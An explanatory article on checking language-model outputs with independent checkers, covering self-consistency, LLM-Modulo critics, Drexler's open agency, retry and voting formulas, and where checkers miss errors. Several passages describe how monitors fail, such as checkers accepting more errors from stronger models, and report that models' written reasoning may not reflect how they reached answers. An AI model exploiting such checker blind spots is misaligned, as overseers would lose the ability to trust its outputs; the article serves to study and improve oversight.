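# Pairing a generative AI with independent checkers: how it works and how much error it removes

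## A fast generator and several separate checkers

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes quickly and fluently, but some of what it writes is wrong. A common remedy is to have separate checkers, which can be programs, other models or people, examine each output before anyone relies on it. The idea draws on the psychology of judgement, computer science research on automated planning, and proposals for making powerful AI systems safe.

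Suppose a housing charity asks a model for a two-page briefing on damp in rented homes. The briefing reads well, but it cites an article that doesn't exist, attributed to a plausible author and a real journal. It also lists three repair costs, £41,250, £18,900 and £27,600, and gives their total as £88,750, which is £1,000 too much. An editor who reads for sense will probably miss both errors. A search of the journal's index would reveal the false citation in seconds, and a spreadsheet would reveal the wrong total. Each check catches only one of the errors, and neither would detect a real article whose findings the briefing misreports.

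The generator is whatever produces the answer, plan, proof or code being checked, which here is the model. A checker is anything that accepts, rejects, scores or criticises that output. The index search and the spreadsheet are rule-based checkers because they apply explicit rules mechanically. A second language model that reads the briefing for mistakes is a model reviewer.

Two checkers are independent if, among wrong outputs, a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Suppose two checkers each miss one invented citation in ten. If they are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred, but if they always miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing, even if a different developer built it. Similarly, a checker may tend to misjudge the same outputs that the generator gets wrong.

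### Random error and bias

The easiest way to check the briefing is to ask the same model for it several more times and compare the results. This can expose random error, which varies between attempts with no consistent direction, but is less useful against bias, or systematic error, which pushes every attempt in the same direction. If the model makes random addition errors, ten attempts will produce different wrong totals and, with luck, several matching correct ones. If the model learned in training to strongly associate an author with a journal, all ten attempts may contain the same invented article, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that it exists.

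For numerical answers there is a formula. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models that estimate how groups of people would judge something, derives the expected squared error of an average of m answers from one model:

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/m

Here μ is the bias, V is the variance of whatever differs between attempts, and γ is the correlation between attempts. Only the last term shrinks as m grows. With a bias of 3, a variance of 16 and no correlation, one answer has an expected squared error of 25. Sixteen answers reduce it to 10, and no number of answers reduces it below 9. With a correlation of 0.25, that lower limit rises to 13.

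Answers such as citations can't be averaged, so for most questions people take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Shen and Yao (2026) work out in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* when this method succeeds. Let p be the share of samples that are right, and κ the share of wrong samples that give the most popular wrong answer. The right answer then leads that wrong answer by p − κ(1 − p), which they call the truth margin. A model that is right only 40% of the time can still get the right answer by voting if its errors are spread out enough. If κ is 0.5, for example, the margin is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. If κ is 0.8, the margin is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08. When the margin is negative, more samples from the same model make the wrong answer more likely to win, because they don't change p or κ.

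In practice κ is often high. When Shen and Yao drew twenty samples per question on two multiple-choice tests, every wrong sample gave the same wrong answer on many of the failed questions. This clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models, so scale alone does not seem to solve the problem.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined votes of fifty samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of the votes, depending on the test condition. If every question had been equally hard and the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options, the figure would have been at most 0.6% in three of the four conditions and 8.8% in the fourth. Some of that gap arises because a few questions are much harder than others. But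 a fixed preference for particular wrong options on each question was enough to reproduce 81% to 93% of the agreement in the failed votes. Such a preference is bias in the sense used here, though the result doesn't show where it came from.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models stand in for individual voters. Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters the models represented worst, five runs gave no measurable improvement over one.

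Changing the wording of a question is a slightly stronger check than repeating it. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) asked a model the same question thirty times, noted the most common answer, and then repeated the question thirty more times in different scenarios. A bias is shallow if it disappears when the framing changes and deep if it persists. Further training reduced shallow biases by 10.3 percentage points but deep ones by only 4.5. The questions had many acceptable answers, so a repeated answer showed a preference more than a mistake.

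Still, the experiment illustrates that whether an error counts as "bias" depends on what one varies, and the case for outside checkers rests on this. An error that recurs in twenty samples of one prompt may disappear when the prompt is reworded. One that persists through every rewording may disappear in a different model, and an index lookup may still catch one that all models share.

### Two systems of thought and a bank of critics

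Many people explain the arrangement by analogy with human thinking. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished System 1 thinking, which is quick, effortless and intuitive, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and able to follow rules. In a familiar puzzle that shows the difference, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but a line of algebra shows that it costs five. Most people who get it wrong say ten cents, so asking more people to answer quickly would not help much.

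Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, applied the comparison to language models. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), whose full title states that these models can't plan but can help planning, called a language model a giant "pseudo System 1". One engineering argument for this was that a language model takes constant time to produce each token, whatever the question. It answers yes or no as fast when asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, a problem that no procedure is sure to finish, as it does when asked an easy question. They argued that whatever the model does in that time cannot be principled reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a set of lecture slides, added that a problem's difficulty therefore has no bearing on a model's ability to guess at it.

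The other part was experimental. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, where each action has preconditions and effects. The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.6% of 600 small Blocksworld problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3%. Kambhampati's group then created Mystery Blocksworld by renaming everything in the same problems, so that picking up and stacking became "attack" and "overcome". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 renamed problems and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so the drop suggested that the models had been retrieving familiar plans instead of working them out. Kambhampati also paid five people to try one renamed problem each, with a bonus for success. All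 five found a valid plan, and he wrote on his slide that "Humans have a System 2". Five people is a very small sample, but the contrast with the models was large.

According to the 2024 paper, the models also could not improve their results by checking their own work. On graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at verifying answers than at finding them. Its self-criticism made the results worse because it rejected correct colourings it had already produced.

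Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can do more than translate for older software, the only role pessimists would give them. They see the models as broad but unreliable stores of knowledge that can propose candidate plans, convert a plan from one format to another, fill out a vague request and help experts write down the rules of a domain. In their design, a set of critics checks each plan and sends rejected ones back to the model with comments for another try. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold, the timeline works and resources suffice. Soft critics judge style and preference. A plan goes out only when every hard critic has passed it, and any guarantee of correctness comes from those critics alone. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, where each specialist, human or automated, can at best certify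 "no objection" from its own point of view.

Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a similar design, an "open agency", in response to a different worry. It is an alternative to the single powerful agent imagined in much writing on AI safety, which forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In an open agency, people supply goals as prompts, and diverse generative models produce diverse plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse and independent critics help to choose among the rest. Separate task-bound agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within schedules and budgets, while other independent mechanisms monitor the results.

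Drexler allows that a single agent may be good at driving a car or playing a board game. The open agency suits work like building a factory or developing a drug, where organisations already keep planning, execution, reporting and auditing apart. This separation is meant to limit the damage from a flaw in any one component, because no component plans, acts and audits itself. The essay argues for a design and reports no experiment.

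### Three claims in one picture

The idea of surrounding a fast generator with careful checkers combines three claims: that a checker should work by explicit principles, as the spreadsheet does; that there should be several checkers; and that their biases should differ from the generator's and from each other's. People easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

Real systems often have one of these properties without the rest. A proof checker applies explicit rules, testing each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, and needs no second checker for what it tests. Five copies of one model, all reading the charity's briefing for errors, are several checkers, but they apply no explicit rules and very probably miss the same errors. A reviewer from another developer may make different errors from the generator, but it also applies no explicit rules.

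The claims also come from different sources. Kahneman's psychology supports only the requirement for explicit principles, since a person has one System 2 and it draws on the same memory as System 1. The requirement for several checkers comes from the bank of critics, which needs them because no single rule covers citations, sums and tone. The requirement for different biases is most prominent in Drexler, whose critics don't need formal guarantees, so much of their value must come from their diversity.

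A checker that follows explicit rules can still be biased. For example, a citation checker whose index omits older journals will reject the same genuine articles every time. But its bias has a different origin from the generator's, and a person can find it by reading the rule.

### What has happened to the argument since 2024

The argument from constant time per token needs restating for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024 and which write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. Each token may still take about the same time, but the number of tokens, and so the total computation, can vary from problem to problem. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a paper from Kambhampati's own group, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) credited o1 with "System 2-like abilities". The preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of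 the disguised ones, and 23.6% of a harder set with up to twenty blocks. It also produced a full plan for 54 of 100 impossible problems. The researchers concluded that o1 was a much better generator but still needed a verifier.

Later models did better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models on 360 new problems written in the style of the International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with no tools, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

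Disguising the names had cut the 2024 models' scores to almost zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, down from 245. Its intermediate text shows that it recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so memory may have helped with those. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also describes the field as having moved from failure to parity with established planners. It is no longer true in general that language models can't plan.

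Language models still can't guarantee that a plan is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues could count the successes only because they checked every plan with VAL, the validation program that the 2024 paper had proposed as a hard critic. Performance also varies between models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash alone solves 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 alone solves 33%. GPT-5.4's figure rose to 100% when it only translated each problem into a formal language, a planner searched for the solution, and a validator tested it.

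The kind of error that remains has also changed. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked three frontier models, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, for the shortest solutions to puzzles with a provable minimum length. Each model produced 960 plans. Every plan was legal and reached the goal, but only 27%, 24% and 10%, respectively, were the shortest possible. A checker that tests only whether a plan works would accept all of these plans, including the majority that a test for optimality would reject.

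*TREK* (2026) tested fifteen AI agents on travel planning. The best agent produced a fully feasible itinerary in 46.2% of cases and the median agent in 6.6%. The best agent met every other kind of requirement at least 86.7% of the time, but met the traveller's unstated needs in only 46.3% of the cases that had any. This complicates the demand for explicit principles, because a rule can test a budget or a train time, but it is much less clear how to write one for a need the traveller never mentioned.

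In a second *Position* paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe reasoning models as the product of using a checker during training. The developer has the model attempt many problems, an external verifier marks the answers, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. This builds some of the checker's work into the generator. But the verifier marks only the final answer, so the intermediate text may not be a valid derivation of it.

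Some evidence suggests that a model's written workings often don't reflect how it reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems with worked solutions. Models that learned from corrupted workings, unrelated to the problem, did about as well as models that learned from correct ones. The length of the workings also bore little relation to the difficulty of the problem. Results from small, purpose-built models may not apply to the largest commercial ones, but the 2025 position paper's advice to base trust in an answer on verifying it doesn't depend on whether they do. The paper also cites a study by its own authors in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its wrong answers.

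Letting the generator reason before it answers is a poor substitute for an independent check. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answer questions immediately and then again after full reasoning. Reasoning fixed many mistakes, but the model still repeated between 26% and 62% of its initial wrong answers exactly, depending on the test.

The analogy is weakest when the checker is itself a language model. A spreadsheet at least resembles System 2 in following rules. A language model reviews the briefing by the same kind of process that produced it, so it may accept the invented citation because such an article sounds likely, which is also why the generator wrote it. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues let language models critique style but not correctness. Better models have weakened the case for such a strict division, but giving a model the role of critic does not make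 its process deliberate.

Drexler also cautions that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", meaning that one large, capable model could fill any or all of the roles in an open agency. A model acting as the critic may therefore have no skill that the generator lacks, and if it is the same model, it has the same training and many of the same biases.

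## How much error a checker removes

A checker can still be useful if it shares some of the generator's biases. How much it helps depends on how often the generator is wrong and on the checker's two error rates. The false acceptance rate, β, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate, α, is the share of right outputs that it rejects.

If a share e of the generator's answers is wrong, then wrong answers get through at a rate of eβ and right answers at a rate of (1 − e)(1 − α). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

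eβ / (eβ + (1 − e)(1 − α))

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (β = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (α = 0.1). The checker accepts 40 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so 5.3% of the accepted answers are wrong, down from 20%. It also rejects 80 right answers, which someone must regenerate, check by hand or do without.

Before the check, the odds of a wrong answer are 1 to 4. The check multiplies these odds by β/(1 − α), the rate at which it accepts wrong answers divided by the rate at which it accepts right ones. Here that ratio is 2/9, so the odds of a wrong answer among those accepted are 1 to 18. A checker therefore helps only if it accepts wrong answers less often than right ones, and it helps more when the ratio is lower.

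Real checkers vary widely in both rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers that developers use in training. The table applies three pairs of rates from that review to the same 1,000 answers.

| Checker | β | α | Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | Right answers rejected, of 800 | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 10% | 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
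| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0 | 83 | 0% |
| Language model as checker | 33.6% | 16.2% | 67 | 130 | 9.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 4 | 314 | 0.8% |

The rule-based checker had the advantage of comparing each answer with an answer key, which nobody has for a new question. Researchers measured AceMath's rates on wrong answers they had made by corrupting right ones, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

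### Adding a second checker

In the example, the effect of adding a second checker with the same rates depends on how much its errors overlap with the first checker's. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it accepts 8 of the 40 wrong answers that got through and 648 of the 720 right ones, and the remaining error falls to 1.2%. If it accepts 60% of the errors the first checker missed, 24 wrong answers get through and the remaining error is 3.6%. If it repeats the first checker's verdicts, the error stays at 5.3%.

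The second checker has a β of 0.2 in all three cases, so a buyer can't tell from that figure alone how much more error it will remove. The buyer needs to know how often it accepts errors that the first checker missed. Measuring that rate requires running both checkers on the same set of answers, each already known to be correct or incorrect.

Full independence is probably rare among language models. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths problems. The judges accepted about half of the answers on average. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. The actual share was a third.

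When any checker can veto an answer, adding checkers can also reject more right answers. Five checkers with an α of 0.1 and independent false alarms reject 41% of right answers (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five raise false alarms on the same answers, they reject only 10%. Ideally, the checkers would miss different errors but raise false alarms on the same right answers.

A veto is especially harmful when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software, with a language model checking each fix. Submitting the agent's only attempt unchecked solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting it only if the checker scored it at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

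### Trying again until an answer passes

When a checker rejects an answer, the usual response is to ask the generator for another until the checker accepts one. This recovers many of the right answers that a strict checker would otherwise lose, but it has a limit.

Take a hard question that the generator gets right 5% of the time, with the same checker as before. Each attempt has a 4.5% chance of being right and accepted (0.05 × 0.9) and a 19% chance of being wrong and accepted (0.95 × 0.2). Whenever the checker accepts something, the chance that it is right is 4.5/23.5, or 19%. Iyengar gives the general formula for up to N attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a right answer is

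(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The success rate is 4.5% with one attempt and 17.8% with ten, and it never exceeds 19%, however many attempts are made. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right, because the same checker, with the same β, judges every attempt.

Letting the generator try again after a rejection can raise the error rate over a whole set of questions. In the example, the generator was wrong 20% of the time. If it has that same chance of error on every question, 5.3% of accepted answers are wrong however many attempts it gets. More attempts do raise the error rate if the errors are pure bias, so that the generator always gets 800 questions right and the other 200 wrong, and the checker judges each attempt independently. A single attempt still leaves 5.3% of accepted answers wrong, but up to three attempts leave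 10.9%, because the checker has more chances to accept a wrong answer to each of the 200 questions. With unlimited attempts, it eventually accepts a wrong answer to every one of them, and the error rate returns to 20%, the same as with no checker.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and used its original tests as the checker. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the accepted programs worked. For several weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make these models as accurate as GPT-4o.

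Researchers also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program that passes the checker does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero.

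### Choosing the number of checkers by cost

If one check leaves too much error, a developer can require several approvals before releasing an answer. Watts and Sokol analyze this method mathematically in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* and call it repeated checking with regeneration. The generator proposes an answer, n copies of a checker each vote on it, and if fewer than k approve, the generator starts again.

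Let b be the share of proposed answers that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad or a good answer collects at least k approvals. If the votes are independent, both chances follow from the binomial distribution. The remaining error is

b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)

which is the formula from the start of this section with the whole panel treated as one checker. If one check costs c times as much as generating an answer, the average cost of each released answer is

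(1 + nc) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)

The developer measures b, c and the approval rates on a sample, tries every combination of n and k, and picks the cheapest one that meets the target.

In the first test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o mini then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single check approved 20.6% of bad answers and 72.9% of good ones, at 29% of the cost of generating an answer. By the formulas, using one check would leave 32% of answers wrong at about 3.2 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Using six checks and requiring three approvals would leave 15.5% wrong at 6.4 times the cost, and requiring four would leave 3.7% wrong at 8.8 times the cost.

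Watts and Sokol then ran the system with six checkers until it had released 1,000 answers, of which 15.6% were wrong. They give the threshold as four approvals, but both their prediction and the share of answers accepted fit a threshold of three. In a second test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret. Checking reduced the share of replies that revealed the password from 22% to 3.2% of those released, compared with a prediction of 2.2%.

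That shortfall probably arises because the simple calculation treats all bad answers as equally easy to catch, when the ones that get through are disproportionately those that checkers find convincing. A second version, which gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, predicted 4.2% for the password test. It also predicts that very low error rates are much harder to reach. In the maths test, the simple version estimates that cutting errors tenfold takes 3.8 times the resources of an unchecked answer, while the second estimates 9.9 times.

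Both versions predict that the error can fall as low as one in a trillion with enough computation. This requires the checkers to approve some good answer more often than every bad one, which nobody can confirm from a sample of 50 or 100 answers. A single wrong answer that nearly every check approves would stop the error from falling below a certain level.

### A better generator can make the checker worse

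So far we have treated β as a fixed property of the checker, but it also depends on the generator's output. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this for cascades, systems in which a cheap model answers every question and an expensive model takes over whenever a checker rejects the answer. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes solved school maths problems, and GPT-4o mini checked their answers without seeing the answer key. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate levelled off at 32 billion parameters.

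The checker accepts a larger share of the large model's wrong answers, which cancels much of the benefit of a better generator. Suppose the small model is wrong on 40% of questions and the large one on 10%, and that α, the share of correct answers the checker rejects, is 0.1 for both. With the measured values of β, the share of wrong answers it accepts, the checker lets through 48 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from the small model and 55 from the large one. The large model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only from 8.2% to 6.4%.

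In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models as both generators and checkers, and also found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved. Fixed tests can also miss more errors from stronger generators. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

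That is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Both can be true because a weak model submits many more wrong programs. If Vicuna were wrong 90% of the time and GPT-4o 10% of the time, and the tests never rejected a correct program, 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

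When a checker gives a score, its tendency to accept more wrong answers from a larger model can be partly fixed by setting a separate pass mark for each generator, which is easy to do. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce. This fix isn't available for a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because it has no pass mark to adjust.

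A stronger checker also helps. On harder maths problems, Rajput and colleagues replaced the checker, GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4.1, and β fell from 0.42 to about 0.05. The new checker rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies an α of about 15%. They stress that this defeats the purpose of a cascade, because the expensive model must answer nearly half of the questions. But most of those rejections were justified, so much of the expense comes from the cheap model's errors.

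None of these rates can be estimated from the checker's verdicts alone. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrections of its rejected answers. The checker's estimate of the error in the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but any checker's estimate leaves out the errors it misses. Estimating β therefore requires a sample of answers that someone has marked by other means.

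### Stricter or more discriminating

A checker can reduce β by rejecting more of everything, but this also raises α. To measure how well a checker distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, researchers often use Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, which is the share of wrong outputs caught minus the share of right outputs rejected. A checker that rejects everything catches every error but has a J of 0, as does one that decides by tossing a coin.

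Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) show in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* how easily a checker that rejects more plans can be mistaken for one that is better at telling correct plans from flawed ones. They studied models that review an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds and order changes, before the agent carries them out. They paired each flawed plan with a correct one that differed by a single action. The reviewer saw one, two, three, five or eight actions at a time, always ending with the action in question. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on retail tasks. Its last column assumes that 20% of plans are wrong.

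| Actions per review | Flawed plans caught | Good plans rejected | J | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 6.0% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 10.3% |
| 8, with the results of earlier actions | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.490 | 7.2% |

Reviewing eight actions at a time caught the largest share of errors, but the reviewer also rejected 29 of the 31 good plans. It approved so few good plans that a larger share of its approvals would be wrong than if it had reviewed one action at a time. All six models that Han and colleagues tested had their highest J at one or two actions, both on retail tasks and on a second set of tasks that used several apps.

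Missing information explains much of the decline. When a model reviews eight actions in advance, it doesn't have the results of the earlier ones, so it can't confirm that an order number in the last one is real. Supplying the recorded results brought J back up to 0.490. Those results don't exist until the agent acts, which is a reason to review its actions in small batches.

J gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, but users may care more about one than the other. In the table of measured rates, the language model has a J of 0.50 and leaves 9.1% error, while AceMath has a J of 0.59 and leaves 0.8%. AceMath is the better choice where a wrong answer does serious harm and it is easy to try again. Where right answers are hard to get, losing 39% of them may matter more than the lower error.

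### When checking is easier than generating

All of this assumes that someone can build a checker with a useful J. The main reason for optimism is that recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two primes to confirm a factorisation, even though finding those primes can be infeasible when the number is large.

A recent example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain class of polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. The conjecture had been open for decades when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample, found with the AI model Claude Fable, on 20 July 2026. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely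 to find it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the same day as the announcement.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap between generating and checking to search. Anyone with a checker can, in principle, use it to generate answers by testing candidates until one passes. The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether there is always a way to avoid that search. For work such as essays, the checker only estimates quality, so choosing the outputs it scores highest raises the average quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is good.

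Checking a fact doesn't save a long search, and the gap between a model's ability to verify a fact and its ability to state it depends on what the model has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to recognise it for longer when trained on other material. Commercial models showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither state nor verify facts that had little coverage in the training data, could only verify facts that had more, and could do both for facts that had plenty. A model reviewer is therefore most useful for facts with moderate coverage in its training data.

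A model used as a reviewer is least reliable for facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a reviewer would approve a housing briefing that quoted last year's grant limit.

Evidence that difficult maths is easier to verify than to solve is ambiguous. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right, which the paper interprets as a sign that verifying is easier. But a model that approved every step would score exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval.

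A checker without an answer key may have to solve much of the problem again, which reduces the advantage of checking. Zhou and colleagues found that models recognise right answers less often on hard problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A stronger checker doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found cases, among both very hard and very easy problems, where GPT-4o improved results no more than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

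The difficulty of checking also depends on what the checker has to establish. It can confirm that a plan reaches its goal by following the steps, but confirming that no shorter plan exists can require a search through the alternatives. Confirming that nobody has ever studied a subject takes far longer than looking up one cited article. Sometimes the generator can do part of this work by supplying evidence with its answer. In convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics about finding the best value under constraints, a solver can attach a certificate that proves its solution is the best possible, and the checker can verify it with a short calculation.

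## Checkers that follow fixed rules

A rule-based checker always gives the same result for the same output, and anyone can read its rules. If the rules are right and cover every requirement, the false acceptance rate is zero, so no wrong answer gets through however many times the generator tries. Few checkers meet that condition. A proof checker comes close, but a citation lookup tests only a small part of what makes a briefing correct.

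### The generate-test-critique loop

Kambhampati's group calls its bank-of-critics design LLM-Modulo. It began as a proposal. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later built it and tested it on four scheduling tasks in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). In one task, trip planning, the system must find a route through several cities with fixed lengths of stay, fixed events and a limited set of flights.

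The loop starts when a program turns the request into a prompt and adds five sample answers that show the required format. The model then returns a candidate itinerary. A format critic tests whether software can read it. If so, three more critics examine it. One compares the length of each stay with the request, one looks up whether the flights exist, and one tests whether the traveller is in the right city for each event.

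Suppose the model has planned four nights in Lisbon instead of three and chosen a flight that doesn't exist. A controller program combines the critics' objections into one message, adds the original request and the rejected itinerary, and sends everything back to the model. The model proposes a new itinerary, and the same critics check it. The loop stops when all of them approve, or after ten rounds.

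A system is sound if every answer it releases is correct, and complete if it finds a correct answer whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, the critics must approve every plan before it is released, so soundness depends on them. They can only approve a good plan if the model proposes one, so completeness depends on the model.

The table shows the share of requests that two models of the time solved, first with a single prompt and then with up to ten rounds of criticism.

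| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180 requests) | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics helped in every case, but GPT-4o still failed on three quarters of the requests in Travel Planner, a benchmark on which people can score 100%. Of the 200 trips with ten cities, it solved six with the critics and none without them.

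Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system releases is guaranteed correct, meaning that it satisfies the rules in the benchmarks' marking code, from which they took their critics. In meeting planning, the aim is to see as many friends as possible in the time available. Apart from the format check, the only critic they describe for this task tests whether each meeting can take place, so a workable schedule that needlessly left out a friend would pass it.

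They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write the critics, and after small repairs these worked as well as the existing ones. This makes the method much easier to set up, but it can also let the generator's biases into the checker, since a model that misreads a requirement may write the same misreading into the rule. A person can check for this by reading the rule once, which is less work than reading every plan.

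These results are now mostly of historical interest, as is an earlier one reported in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), where the VAL validator raised success on Blocksworld to 82% within fifteen rounds. More recent systems often give the software a larger role. *SokoBench* (2026) uses puzzles about pushing boxes through a maze. In one pipeline, a reasoning model only translates each puzzle for a conventional planner, the arrangement that worked so well for GPT-5.4, and a parser checks whether the translation is well formed. This pipeline was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. The model can also write a well-formed description of the wrong puzzle, which passes the parser and leads the planner to solve the wrong problem.

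Travel planning has a similar weakness. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, points out that the tests of LLM-Modulo used simplified requests without the rich preferences of real travellers. The critics may therefore check a much smaller share of a real customer's requirements than of the benchmark's.

### How a proof checker works

Fixed rules cover mathematics more completely than any other field. The most widely discussed proof checker is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, which describes what a piece of code has to produce, and a proof of the statement is code of that type. Lean checks a proof by testing whether the code has that type.

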